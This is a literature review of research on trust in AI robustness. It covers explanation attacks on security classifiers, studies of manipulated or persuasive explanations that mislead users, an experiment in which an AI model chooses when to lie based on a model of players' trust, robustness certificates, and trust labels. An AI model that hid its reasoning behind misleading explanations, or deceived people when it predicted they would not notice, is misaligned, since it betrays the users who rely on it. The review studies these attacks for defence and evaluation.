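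A single session may still mislead, because analysts' trust changes over time. Singh and Mulgund, in *How do Cybersecurity Professionals Calibrate Trust and Justification*, describe security staff alternating between deferring to AI and doubting it as their attention shifts from the original signal to the explanation. Confidence tends to rise after visible successes and fall after errors, according to the University at Buffalo's *AI in cybersecurity shifts the burden from alerts to explanations*, which covers the same research.

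*Calibrating Trust in AI-Driven Cyber Defenses* found that, in simulated security centres, the wording of explanations and the frequency of high-confidence alerts influenced whether people relied too much on the AI or stayed sceptical.

### Warnings for ordinary users

Most people meet security classifiers through browser and email warnings. They know less than analysts do, so an explanation has more to teach them.

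*Explain, Don't Just Warn!* (Saha Roy, Torres and Nilizadeh, 2025) describes PhishXplain, a browser extension that replaces the standard warning about phishing sites, which are fake websites that try to steal information. When the browser flags a site, a small language model on the user's computer picks out up to four suspicious features, such as a misspelled address or an unusual request for a password. The warning lists them and marks them on a picture of the site.

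The researchers showed four warnings to each of 150 people. Half saw PhishXplain's version and half saw a generic one. Everyone then judged eight new sites with no warnings shown.

| | Explained warnings | Generic warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing sites judged correctly | 87% | 60% |
| Genuine sites judged correctly | 74% | 65% |
| Confidence in own judgments (1 to 5) | 3.83 | 2.77 |
| Helpfulness of the warnings (1 to 5) | 4.64 | 3.09 |

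Participants who saw explained warnings judged an average of 6.44 of the eight sites correctly, compared with 5.16 for those who saw generic ones, although the published counts for each site imply 5.03 for the second group. The difference on genuine sites wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.055). People who knew little about security gained most, averaging 5.0 correct answers with generic warnings and 6.8 with explained ones. Those who knew most averaged 7.3 and 7.5, but they had almost no room to improve.

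The study by Saha Roy and colleagues is good evidence that explanations can teach people to recognize phishing, at least for a few minutes and on sites chosen to share features with the ones in the warnings. It is weaker evidence about trust. They write that explained warnings increased trust, but they asked participants about helpfulness and confidence, and people who feel more confident in their own judgment may rely on a warning less. All four warnings were also correct, so the study didn't test whether participants would reject a false one.

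PhishXplain's explanations also don't show how robust the detector is. The browser's own tool decides whether to flag a site, mainly by checking lists of known phishing addresses, and PhishXplain examines the page only afterwards. Its explanations can therefore describe the website accurately without reflecting why the detector flagged it. In a month-long test, the browser flagged 7,091 of 8,752 phishing addresses, and PhishXplain explained 94% of those. It couldn't explain the other 1,661 because the browser hadn't flagged them, so users would have needed to recognize the signs themselves.

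In *Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?*, Cau, Desolda and colleagues (2025) told 750 people that the study was a test of a new email program and gave each person 14 emails to read. Clicking a link in either of two phishing emails brought up a warning, and so did clicking a link in one of the genuine emails, where the warning was false. Participants could go back or continue to the site.

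The warning had five versions, each seen by 150 people. Experts wrote the explanations for one version. Two language models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B, each wrote the explanations for two others, one with feature-based explanations, which named something suspicious in the email, and one with counterfactual explanations, which described what would have made the email safe.

Trust ratings didn't differ significantly between the five versions. Participants found Llama's warnings easier to understand than the experts' (p = 0.002 for feature-based explanations and 0.005 for counterfactual ones), but the clearer warnings didn't protect them better. People continued to the phishing site 14.6% of the time with Llama's feature-based warnings and 7.5% of the time with Claude's, though this difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.084).

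Cau and colleagues conclude that Claude can replace human experts without reducing protection, because results for the two didn't differ significantly. But finding no significant difference doesn't prove there is none, especially when so few people click through. The study also had no group without explanations. It relied instead on an earlier experiment with the same procedure, in which explanations cut clicks on phishing links from 20.8% to 11.8%.

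The false warning is the most informative test of calibrated trust, because someone with well-calibrated trust would continue much more often when the warning was wrong. The figures below combine the results for both language models.

| Explanation | Continued after a correct warning | Continued after a false warning |
|---|---|---|
| Feature-based | 11.0% | 14.1% |
| Counterfactual | 12.0% | 10.0% |

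People obeyed false warnings about as often as correct ones. After false warnings, fewer people continued to the genuine link when the explanation was counterfactual than when it was feature-based, but the difference wasn't significant. Cau and colleagues present the lower figure as an advantage, although their own description of the method treats a higher figure as better for false warnings. Among people who saw Llama's feature-based explanations, those who trusted the warning more were less likely to continue after the false one, so their trust helped mislead them. This was one of many results the researchers tested, so it could be a coincidence.

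### Attacks that change the explanation

An attacker may be able to change an explanation without changing the detector's answer. One engineer in Mink and colleagues' study feared that a wrong explanation could convince an analyst that a real attack was a false alarm. The analyst might then fail to stop an attack that the detector had correctly flagged.

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, concluded that explanation methods were vulnerable to attack, but that attacking them was harder in security than with images. An attacker can brighten a pixel slightly, but can only add or remove a program's request for camera access. Careless changes to a program's code may also break it.

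Rajhans and Khawarey (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measured how attacks affect the SHAP explanations of security classifiers. They used four datasets about phishing addresses and network traffic to train two kinds of model, XGBoost and a random forest, which averages the answers of many decision trees. Their attacks could move each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations, and their robustness score is a model's average accuracy over attacks of every size from zero to that limit.

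The two attacks used give very different results for XGBoost. ZOO nudges each feature and measures how the model's output changes. Because XGBoost's output is flat between cut-offs, most nudges change nothing, and the attack moves the input almost at random. Square Attack tries random changes and keeps the ones that increase the model's error.

| Data | XGBoost's clean accuracy | Robustness, ZOO | Robustness, Square Attack | Explanation stability, ZOO |
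|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing addresses | 98.1% | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.111 |
| Network traffic (UNSW-NB15) | 97.4% | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.068 |
| Traffic from connected devices | 99.8% | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.159 |
| Encrypted traffic | 99.9% | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.056 |

Square Attack shows that XGBoost is not very robust, but a company that tested it only with ZOO would think it was. ZOO also changed the explanations even where it hardly changed the answers, so stable answers don't guarantee stable explanations, as with image networks. This can happen when a small change to the input moves some features across their cut-offs, which alters their shares of the prediction but leaves the total on the same side of the decision threshold. An analyst would then see a correct alert with different reasons attached.

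How different the reasons would look is less clear, because of how the stability score works. If $D(\epsilon)$ is the average change in the SHAP values under an attack of size $\epsilon$, the score is

$$\text{stability}=1-\frac{1}{\epsilon_{\max}}\int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}}\frac{D(\epsilon)}{D(\epsilon_{\max})}\,d\epsilon$$

Dividing by $D(\epsilon_{\max})$ removes the size of the change, so the score reflects only how early the SHAP values change as the attack grows. If they drift at a steady rate, the score is 0.5, however much they change in total. If they change completely under the weakest attack and then stay the same, the score is close to 0. XGBoost's score of 0.111 on phishing addresses means the average drift was 89% of the maximum, so most of the change came under very weak attacks. The score doesn't show whether the change was large or whether the features at the top of an analyst's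 list were different.

Rajhans and Khawarey acknowledge that the stability score is relative, and one of their results shows why this is a problem. On encrypted traffic, Square Attack changed XGBoost's SHAP values about ten times as much as the random forest's, yet XGBoost scored better (0.176 against 0.093). The tenfold difference is also hard to interpret, because the two models' SHAP values are in different units.

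The results are also limited as a guide to real attacks. ZOO moves XGBoost's inputs almost at random, so much of the drift in the table is a response to something like noise, and a deliberate attack on the explanations might do more damage. But the attacks changed each feature separately, which can produce impossible records, such as network traffic whose byte count doesn't fit its number of packets. A real attacker would have less freedom because they would have to avoid such records.

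Rajhans and Khawarey also used adversarial training to make the detectors more robust. On phishing addresses, XGBoost's robustness score under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while clean accuracy fell by only 0.1 percentage points. This was a much better trade-off than adversarial training produced on CIFAR-10, but the small loss of accuracy could still annoy analysts. The test data had equal numbers of phishing and genuine addresses, so if all the extra errors were false alarms, the detector would wrongly flag another 0.2% of genuine addresses. In the example with 100,000 domains, that would mean about 200 more false alarms. The before-and-after comparison covers accuracy under attack but not explanation stability, so it doesn't show whether the more robust detector would also give analysts more stable explanations.

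### What a field study would have to record

There is still no direct evidence on whether security staff trust a robust detector more, because none of these studies both varied robustness and had human participants. Rajhans and Khawarey varied robustness but had no participants. Roch and colleagues, Saha Roy and colleagues, Cau and colleagues, and Rastogi and colleagues (in their pilot) varied explanations or warnings instead. Mink and colleagues only interviewed people.

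A field study could assign analysts at random to an ordinary detector or a more robust one, without telling them which. The researchers would need to set both detectors to raise false alarms at the same rate, since analysts might otherwise react to the false alarms alone. They would also have to plant harmless imitation attacks, some of them disguised to evade detection, because real attacks are rare and nobody can count the ones that go unnoticed. For each alert or planted attack, they would record:

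- whether the detector flagged it, with what confidence, and whether it was real
- which explanation the analyst saw, whether they opened it, and whether its main features would have changed under a slight disturbance
- the analyst's judgment before and after reading the explanation, the action they took, and how long it took
- when the analyst learned the outcome, if they ever did.

Analysts would also rate their trust every week, and the researchers would record each analyst's seniority and workload, along with any recent failure that colleagues were talking about.

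The dates on which analysts learned of missed attacks may be the most important data to record, and they are easy to omit. If robustness affects trust through experience, the two groups should trust their detectors about equally until they learn of the misses, and the group with the ordinary detector should then lose trust. An earlier difference in trust would have to come from something else the analysts could see, such as the explanations. If learning of the misses did not change trust, a company could make its detector more robust without its security staff trusting it more.

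## Whether trust can be manipulated while the model stays intact

Adversarial training protects a model's answers, but users may also see a reason for each answer. Separate software generates these reasons in many systems, and anyone who controls it can mislead users without changing the model, its inputs or its answers. High robust accuracy doesn't prevent this, because the attacker doesn't need to fool the model.

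### One model, four descriptions

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested the idea with a model that advises judges on bail. They asked 47 law students which of 37 facts about a defendant such a model should use. The students objected most to race and gender. They most wanted it to use whether the defendant had been in jail before and whether they had ever failed to appear in court. The researchers then built a model that used race and gender and ignored the two facts the students most wanted. It was correct for 83% of defendants.

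The model was a short list of if-then rules, so people could read it directly. The researchers also generated three explanations in the same form, each giving nearly the same answers as the model. They showed 41 of the students one of the four lists and asked whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the students saw | Uses race and gender | Uses the two wanted facts | Same answer as the model | Would trust the model |
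|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

The groups had only about ten students each, but a gap as wide as the one between 1 student in 11 and 7 in 10 would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. The students' written comments also show that they based their decisions mainly on whether race and gender appeared.

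The misleading explanations scored well on fidelity because Lakkaraju and Bastani used a common way of measuring it, which compares only answers:

$$\text{fidelity}=1-\Pr\big[E(x)\neq B(x)\big]$$

Here $B(x)$ is the model's answer for defendant $x$ and $E(x)$ is the answer the explanation's rules give. Suppose that everyone in one district is Black and everyone in another is white. A model that uses race and an explanation that mentions only the district would agree about every defendant, so the explanation would have perfect fidelity on this measure and still hide the model's use of race. Real data are less extreme, but other facts about a person often reveal their race fairly well.

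By Jacovi and Miller's definition, most of this trust was unwarranted. The model was the same in all four groups, so its trustworthiness can't explain why trust ranged from 9% to 88%. However, the students answered one hypothetical question about a model whose main fault was unfairness. They might have reacted differently to an explanation that hid a vulnerability to attacks, since few people have views on which features a robust model should use.

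### Wrong answers with persuasive explanations

Fan, Zhang and Yuan (2026), in *When AI Persuades*, studied explanations written by language models. In the attack they describe, the attacker can't change the question, the model or its answer, and controls only how the explanation presents a wrong answer. They measure the attack's success by the trust miscalibration gap:

$$\Delta T(q,s)=\mathbb{E}_u\big[T(u,q,e_A(q,s))\big]-\mathbb{E}_u\big[T(u,q,e_B(q))\big]$$

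$T$ is the trust rating, from 1 to 7, that user $u$ gives on question $q$. $e_A(q,s)$ is the attacker's explanation, written in style $s$, and $e_B(q)$ is a benign one. $\mathbb{E}_u$ averages over users. If the attacker's explanations average a rating of 4 and the benign ones 5, the gap is −1, so users have noticed something wrong. A gap of zero means they trust both equally.

The 205 participants came from a US university and an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Each saw 40 multiple-choice exam questions, on subjects from medicine to law, with an AI's answer and a short explanation. Ten of the answers were right and 30 were wrong. Participants rated their trust and gave a reason for the rating. The table shows average ratings. The averages for all ratings were calculated from the published group averages.

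| Ratings | Right answers | Wrong answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 4.81 | 4.43 | −0.38 |
| Reason given: the explanation | 4.59 | 4.53 | −0.06 |
| Reason given: own knowledge | 5.76 | 4.47 | −1.29 |
| Reason given: attitude to AI | 3.98 | 4.03 | +0.05 |
| Easy questions | 4.98 | 3.69 | −1.29 |
| Medium questions | 4.88 | 4.79 | −0.09 |
| Hard questions | 4.53 | 4.73 | +0.20 |

Participants gave the explanation as their reason about 65% of the time, for right and wrong answers alike. In those cases, the gap between right and wrong answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.253). The gap was much wider when participants used their own knowledge or the question was easy, which fits Lu and colleagues' finding that people lose more trust in a model when it errs on easy pictures. The gap also varied by subject. Wrong answers about politics and history scored 3.71 against 5.00 for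 right ones, but in biology and medicine wrong answers scored higher than right ones (5.10 against 4.76).

Fan and colleagues conclude that people who rely on explanations can't detect wrong answers. They also report a positive gap, but their own formula gives a negative average. Wrong answers scored higher only in some groups of questions, such as the hard ones.

### Why 4.53 and 4.59 prove less than they seem to

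The near-equal ratings come from trials that Fan and colleagues selected by the participant's stated reason. Someone who recognized an answer as wrong would tend to cite their own knowledge, so their rating would not be in the explanation group. The remaining ratings would come mostly from people who couldn't tell whether the answer was right, and who would rate right and wrong answers about equally even if the explanations had no effect on them. The gap of −0.38 across all ratings avoids this problem.

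The reasons participants gave are also ambiguous. To give their own knowledge as the reason, they had to tick "I am confident in the answer, regardless of the explanation". Someone who knew that the AI's answer was wrong might not have ticked this. The option about the explanation covered both convincing and unconvincing ones, so the 65% includes people who found the explanation unconvincing.

A more serious problem is that the benign and adversarial conditions differed in whether the answer was right, and perhaps also in how the explanation was written. Fan and colleagues' definition says the benign explanations used no persuasive strategy, but their description of the experiment says both conditions used the same template. Suppose that a wrong answer costs $a$ points of trust and a persuasive style adds $b$ points. If the benign explanations were plain, the gap is

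$$\Delta T=b-a$$

A gap of −0.06 could then mean that persuasion raised trust by a full point and the error lowered it by slightly more, or that neither had much effect. If both conditions used the same persuasive template, the gap is $-a$, and researchers can't tell from it whether the style mattered. They could separate the two effects by testing right and wrong answers, each with both plain and persuasive explanations. They would also need some wrong answers with no explanation.

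The AI in this study was wrong three times out of four, which few people would tolerate in a real product. Average trust fell by about 0.005 points per question, or 0.2 points over the session. Users of a system that is wrong once in 20 answers may read its explanations less critically, but an obvious error may surprise them more. Fan and colleagues' results can't show which effect would be stronger.

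The ratings are also only loosely connected to reliance. Fan and colleagues define the rating as willingness to rely on the answer, but the question on the sample screen was "how much you trust the AI-generated explanation for this question". Participants didn't have to choose an answer, so the study has no measure of agreement or switching. They also lost nothing by trusting a wrong answer.

### Separating the explanation from the answer

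*Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) includes the comparison missing from Fan and colleagues' study. Its 1,192 participants rated 20 news headlines or trivia statements from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on each, and could then revise their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the word "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3, an early large language model.

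A wrong verdict without an explanation raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points (p = 0.009) and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72 (p = 0.0001). The verdict was equally wrong in both cases, so the extra change must come from the explanation. The explanation accounted for about 30% of the total effect, and the wrong verdict accounted for the rest.

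Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs more than honest ones did. This may be partly because people who already rate a true headline as probably true can't move much further in that direction. The trivia items also need caution, because at least one "deceptive" explanation was correct. In that example, the researchers treat the claim that an aeroplane's black box is black as true and an explanation that it is orange as deceptive, but flight recorders are orange.

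The researchers measured belief in single statements. Li and Yin (2024), in *Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested whether altered explanations could change decisions while the AI's predictions stayed the same. They used four tasks:

- predicting whether a person earns more than $50,000
- predicting whether a defendant will reoffend
- judging whether a text is politically biased
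- judging whether a text is toxic.

Li and Yin recorded how 272 people responded to predictions explained with LIME, SHAP or altered versions of them. They used these records to train a small neural network for each task that predicted a person's decision from the case, the AI's answer and the weights in the explanation. The networks were right 65% to 79% of the time. They then used the networks to find explanation weights that should push people towards unfair decisions, such as judging men to be high earners and women to be low earners. This required no access to the AI model. The altered weights still had to support the AI's answer overall, so that the explanation wouldn't openly contradict it.

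About 900 new participants then made decisions with LIME, SHAP or the manipulated explanations. Li and Yin compared error rates between groups of people or texts. For example, they measured how much more often participants mistook a low earner for a high earner when the person was a man than when she was a woman. Manipulated explanations significantly widened the gap in this kind of error for income and reoffending (p < 0.05), and marginally for toxicity (p < 0.1). For political bias, they widened the gap in the opposite error, missing a biased text (p < 0.01). The effect on unfairness was significant in three of the eight comparisons, which is a narrower result than Li and Yin's statement that people are "easily influenced" suggests.

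Ratings of trust, transparency and usefulness didn't differ significantly between the manipulated explanations and the others. People may still have felt a difference, and each person saw only one type of explanation, so they had nothing to compare it with. Even so, a company that monitored trust only by survey could miss an attack that was already changing its users' decisions.

The same method can also help users. When Li and Yin altered explanations to combine the strengths of people and the AI, participants made more accurate decisions than they did with LIME or SHAP in three of the four tasks. Participants didn't rate these explanations differently either. An explanation can therefore improve decisions even when it doesn't describe what the model did, but users who can't tell a helpful alteration from a harmful one have to trust the intentions of whoever made it.

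### An assistant that estimates how much people trust it

An attacker who controls the assistant's answers can also take users' trust into account when planning an attack. This is a different threat, because the answers no longer come from an intact model. But the attacker still doesn't alter any inputs, so a test of robust accuracy wouldn't detect the attack.

In *Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale and colleagues, 2025), 25 teams of three students played 25 rounds of a trivia game with an AI assistant. In each round, every player divided influence points among the team members and the assistant, and the team scored the points given to whoever was right. The assistant was right 75% of the time in the first ten rounds. In the other 15, it used a model of how the players would respond to choose when to give a wrong answer.

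For 12 teams, this model came from earlier psychological research. It treats trust as a probability that rises with each success and falls with each failure. After $n_s$ successes and $n_f$ failures, the average is

$$\text{expected trust}=\frac{1+w_s n_s}{2+w_s n_s+w_f n_f}$$

The weights $w_s$ and $w_f$ set how strongly a person reacts to successes and failures. With both weights at 1, eight right answers and two wrong ones give an expected trust of 75%. If failures count three times as much, expected trust falls to 56%. Given these weights, an assistant could estimate how much influence it would lose with its next wrong answer. For the other 13 teams, the assistant used a neural network trained on data from such games.

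Teams that faced the neural-network version scored significantly less per round than they had in the first ten rounds (p < 0.01). With the psychological model, the fall wasn't significant (p = 0.12). Players learned to distrust the neural-network version, and the points they gave its answers fell steadily (p < 0.001). But Musaffar and colleagues conclude that the players learned too late. This happened even though players found out the right answer after every round, which most users of AI don't.

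Part of the loss may come from having a less accurate teammate. No team played with an assistant that gave the same number of wrong answers at random, so the experiment can't show how much the assistant gained by predicting trust. The neural-network version did more harm than the other one (p < 0.05), which suggests that better predictions help an attacker, unless that version also gave wrong answers more often.

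### Explanations can also expose errors

Companies could block attacks on explanations by not showing any, but users would lose a possible way to catch the model's mistakes. In many settings an attacker also has to fool the user because, as *When and How to Fool Explainable Models (and Humans) with Adversarial Examples* (2021) points out, a user who sees a wrong answer may be able to correct it. The attack therefore works best when the input is ambiguous or the user has no control over what happens next.

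An explanation can make the attacker's task harder. *Unifying Model Explainability and Robustness via Machine-Checkable Concepts* (2020) describes a survey in which people tried to tell attacked images from unaltered ones. They did little better than chance with ordinary attacks, but significantly better when the attack also had to produce an explanation that matched the wrong answer, because this required larger changes to the image. Software can also check a model's explanations for signs of attack. Saito and Wang's detector, described in *Explaining Away Attacks Against Neural Networks* (2020), did this with more than 99% accuracy in their tests. Both methods assume that the explanation comes from the model, so an attacker who can replace the explanation doesn't need to change the image any further.

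The best evidence that explanations help people anticipate errors comes from Folke, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*. They used unaltered photographs that a classifier confidently gets wrong although people find them easy, so no attacker was involved. Each of the 160 participants saw photographs with two possible labels and guessed which one the classifier had chosen. Some also saw saliency maps, example pictures from the two categories, or both. The researchers' statistical model implies these rates of correct guesses for a typical participant:

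| Photographs | No explanation | Saliency maps | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural adversarial images, classifier wrong | 26% | 49% | 35% |
| Ordinary images, classifier wrong | 27% | 44% | 32% |
| Ordinary images, classifier right | 97% | 95% | 88% |

Without an explanation, people mostly assumed that the classifier would label an image as they would. Saliency maps nearly doubled their success on the natural adversarial images, to 49%, probably by showing that the classifier was relying on strange parts of the image. But there were only two labels, so people would have done about as well by guessing. The maps seem to have made people doubt the classifier without helping them tell reliably when it was wrong.

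The maps also made users about two and a half percentage points less accurate at predicting the classifier's answers on photographs it got right. If users saw only those photographs and natural adversarial images, the maps would improve their overall accuracy when the classifier was wrong more than roughly 10% of the time, but would slightly reduce it when the classifier was very accurate.

Stock and Cisse (2017), in *ConvNets and ImageNet Beyond Accuracy*, also present their results as evidence that explanations reduce the harm from attacks, but the results suggest that explanations increase it. They altered ImageNet pictures to fool a network, which cut its accuracy from 77% to 8%, and asked people whether the label the network then gave each picture was relevant to it. Five people judged each picture, and at least four had to say yes to count as agreement. People who saw the whole picture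 agreed with 22% of the labels. When others saw only the eight patches that LIME ranked as most important, agreement rose to 31%.

Stock and Cisse call this mitigation because more of the network's answers seemed reasonable. Some were reasonable, since a photograph can contain several objects and the network may have named a real one that wasn't the official answer. But Stock and Cisse also found cases where the patches removed the context and made a wrong label look plausible. A user who believes that label has accepted the attacker's answer. The experiment also replaced the picture with the explanation, whereas most users would see both, so it doesn't show what effect LIME would have on them.

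### Defences that few people have tested

Lakkaraju and Bastani gave six of their law students a tool for exploring the bail model, which could show how the model treated defendants of different races and genders. Only one of the six would have trusted the model, compared with 9% of students who saw its actual rules and 88% of those who saw the most misleading explanation. Six people are too few for a precise estimate. If half of all law students would trust the model after using the tool, about 11% of groups of six would still include at most one who did. The tool also has to show the model's behavior accurately, so it wouldn't help if the attacker controlled it too.

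A fidelity check that compares outputs wouldn't have caught the misleading bail explanations, because they matched the model's outputs at least 97% of the time. An auditor with access to the model could instead change only a defendant's race and see whether the model's output changed.

Fan and colleagues propose having software check every number and citation in an explanation and mark those it can't verify. They also suggest restricting explanations to a fixed format and warning users more strongly on difficult questions. They didn't build or test any of these defences.

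Evidence checks could catch an invented statistic but would miss an explanation that uses true facts to support a conclusion that doesn't follow. Danry and colleagues found that such illogical explanations increased belief in false headlines by 0.35 points less than logical ones did (p = 0.02), though the difference wasn't significant for true headlines. They recommend teaching people to spot bad arguments, but they didn't train anyone, and their other results give some reason to doubt that it would help. People who did well on a test of reflective thinking weren't significantly less affected by wrong verdicts, with or without explanations. When a deceptive explanation supported a false headline, people who considered themselves knowledgeable about the topic believed the headline slightly more (p = 0.02).

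Li and Yin recommend protecting records of how people respond to AI, because an attacker could use the records to predict users' decisions. Protecting them would make an attack less convenient but wouldn't prevent one, because an attacker could collect new records. Li and Yin collected all the records they needed by paying fewer than 300 people online.

Users could also check answers themselves. Fan and colleagues' participants distinguished right answers from wrong ones much better when they relied on their own knowledge, so access to reliable information might help. Their experiment couldn't test this, because the survey warned people who left the page and the researchers excluded nine who did so more than five times. A follow-up could let half the participants look things up, pay everyone for correct final answers, and record how long each decision took. If people checked only the answers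 they doubted, a persuasive explanation could still mislead them by making a wrong answer seem not worth checking.

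## Whether labels, certificates and audits raise trust

When users can't see how robust a model is, someone else can test it and vouch for it. This assurance might be a mathematical proof about a single answer, a label on a smart fridge or an auditor's report on a whole company. It could give users a good reason to trust robust models more than fragile ones, but only if robust models are more likely to receive it.

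### What a robustness certificate guarantees

Some of the most precise certificates come from randomized smoothing, a method that turns any classifier into a new one with a provable guarantee. The new classifier makes many copies of a picture, adds random noise to each and runs the original classifier on all of them. Its answer is the most common result:

$$g(x)=\arg\max_{c}\;\Pr\big[f(x+z)=c\big],\qquad z\sim\mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I)$$

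Here $f$ is the original classifier, $g$ is the smoothed one, $c$ is a possible answer, and $z$ is the noise. The noise level $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the change to each pixel, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1.

Suppose a road-sign classifier can answer only 35 or 85, and it labels at least a share $p$ of the noisy copies as 35. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the smoothed classifier will then answer 35 for every disturbance $\delta$ shorter than

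$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

The length of a disturbance is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes. The value $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the point on a standard bell curve with a share $p$ of the area to its left. For $p=0.9$ this value is about 1.28, so with a noise level of 0.25 the guaranteed radius is $0.25\times1.28=0.32$.

The proof considers the worst case. When an attacker moves the picture by $\delta$, all the noisy copies move with it. Cohen and colleagues show that the original classifier would lose the most votes if a flat boundary, at right angles to $\delta$, separated its two answers. The share of copies still labelled 35 would then be

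$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(p)-\frac{\lVert\delta\rVert}{\sigma}\right)$$

With a disturbance of length 0.2, the share of votes for 35 falls from 90% to 68%, so 35 still wins. At 0.32 the share reaches 50%, and beyond that the answer could change. The radius of 0.32 also holds with more than two possible answers, because the others together get at most 10% of the votes.

Nobody can calculate $p$ exactly for a neural network, so engineers estimate it by sampling. If the network gives the same answer for 930 of 1,000 noisy copies, the engineers can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.9.

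A radius of 0.32 is small. An attacker limited to it could change one pixel by about 82 of the usual 255 brightness levels, or 1,000 pixels by between two and three levels each. More noise can extend the guarantee but lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues' classifier with a noise level of 0.25 was right on about 67% of undisturbed pictures, and on 49% it was both right and guaranteed within a radius of 0.5. Their best results at a radius of 3 required a noise level of 1, which reduced accuracy on undisturbed pictures to 44%, with 12% both right and guaranteed within that larger radius.

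The great advantage of a certificate over an ordinary robustness test is that no new attack can break it within the stated radius. But it leaves out a lot:

- Other disturbances. If tape darkens 100 pixels of a sign by 200 brightness levels each, the disturbance has a length of about 7.8, which is 24 times the certified radius. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes methods that certify regions of other shapes, but each guarantee still has a boundary.
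- Whether the answer is right. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses Cohen and colleagues' procedure on attacked pictures, and certifies that every picture within some distance of them gets the same wrong answer.
- The version in use. The guarantee covers the smoothed classifier, which has to process many copies of each picture. A company that certified this version and then sold the faster original would be selling an uncertified product.
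- The rest of the system. An attacker could still corrupt the training data, replace the explanation or tamper with the software that acts on the answer.

### How people understand a mathematical promise

Few drivers could say whether a radius of 0.32 should reassure them. The nearest evidence on how people understand such promises concerns differential privacy, a formal guarantee about data. An analysis is differentially private if its results would be almost equally likely with or without any one person's record. If $D$ and $D'$ are two sets of data that differ by one record, the analysis $M$ must satisfy

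$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\;\le\;e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]$$

for every set of possible results $S$. The strength of the promise depends on $\varepsilon$. At 0.1, one person's record can make a result at most 10.5% more likely. At 5, it can make the result 148 times more likely, yet a company could describe both systems as differentially private.

The two guarantees are closely related. Cohen and colleagues note that earlier researchers introduced smoothing as "PixelDP" and proved the first guarantee using inequalities from differential privacy.

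Cummings, Kaptchuk and Redmiles (2021), in *"I need a better description"*, surveyed 2,424 people about differential privacy. People were more willing to share data when leaks were less likely, so they cared about the protection it offers. But organisations' descriptions of differential privacy gave them haphazard expectations, which could be wrong for a given system.

Robustness certificates could easily cause the same problem. A buyer who reads "certified robust" might assume that the model's answers are right, or that tape can't fool it. The analogy with differential privacy is limited, though, because people who share data decide whether to accept a risk to themselves, while users of a classifier also have to decide which of its answers to accept.

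### Whether trust follows the label or the product

Most people will encounter assurances as simple labels, and a label can raise trust even without numbers. Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, interviewed 12 people and surveyed 302 in Switzerland. Survey participants picked one high-stakes use of AI (medical diagnosis, hiring or loan approval) and one low-stakes use (music, route planning or price comparison). They rated each from 0 to 100, learned about a real Swiss certification label, and then rated both uses again as if the AI had earned it.

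| Average rating | Without label | With label |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, high stakes | 49.4 | 58.5 |
| Trust, low stakes | 66.7 | 73.3 |
| Willingness to use, high stakes | 52.9 | 61.3 |
| Willingness to use, low stakes | 71.5 | 76.2 |

All four increases were statistically significant. But participants all rated the AI first without the label and then with it, so some may have guessed what the researchers expected. The study had no comparison group that gave both ratings without seeing a label, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from asking twice.

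The study also can't show whether trust depended on quality, because Scharowski and colleagues didn't vary the quality of the AI or the label. Independent auditors check 35 criteria for the label, and a committee reviews their report. However, the published examples of the label's security and reliability criteria are encryption and continuity of service, so a classifier that tape can fool might still qualify. Some interviewees worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". One wanted to know whether the AI was right 99% of the time or only 80%.

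Pfeuffer (2026), in *The Impact of AI Trustworthiness Labels on the Perception of AI Products*, showed 100 participants invented smart fridges and voice assistants with a red, yellow or green label, or none. Participants read that the colour indicated how well a product met the European Commission's seven criteria for trustworthy AI. Trust in the product and willingness to use it both rose with the rating on the label. Advertising slogans had no effect on trust.

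People can therefore respond to the level shown on a label as well as to its presence. In Lee and See's terms, a label with several levels could improve resolution, because trust would vary more sharply with quality. People with higher self-reported AI literacy also distinguished more strongly between the levels. But Pfeuffer assigned the colours at random to fictional products, so participants were responding to a quality rating they couldn't check. They would presumably have trusted a false green label just as much.

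Pfeuffer also found that people rated products without a label about the same as those with a yellow one, and calls this a bias. Assuming that a product is average seems reasonable if nobody has tested it. It becomes a mistake when labels are common but voluntary, because companies will display green labels and withhold red ones, so unlabelled products will be worse than average.

Researchers have to vary both a system's label and its quality to separate their effects. *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary by the vendor OwnYourAI of an experiment of the same name, describes how 644 participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestations. The system was either reliable or unreliable, and some participants were told that it was certified.

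Before use, participants trusted a certified system more (3.53 against 3.19) and were slightly less vigilant. After use, reliability was the strongest predictor of trust, and certification had no direct effect. Yin and colleagues similarly found that a model's stated accuracy mattered less once people had seen its record.

Certification raised people's expectations, so they were more disappointed when a certified system performed badly, and this reduced their trust. But certification also led users of the unreliable system to follow its correct advice more often. A label may therefore keep some people from rejecting a system, and its good advice, after a few errors.

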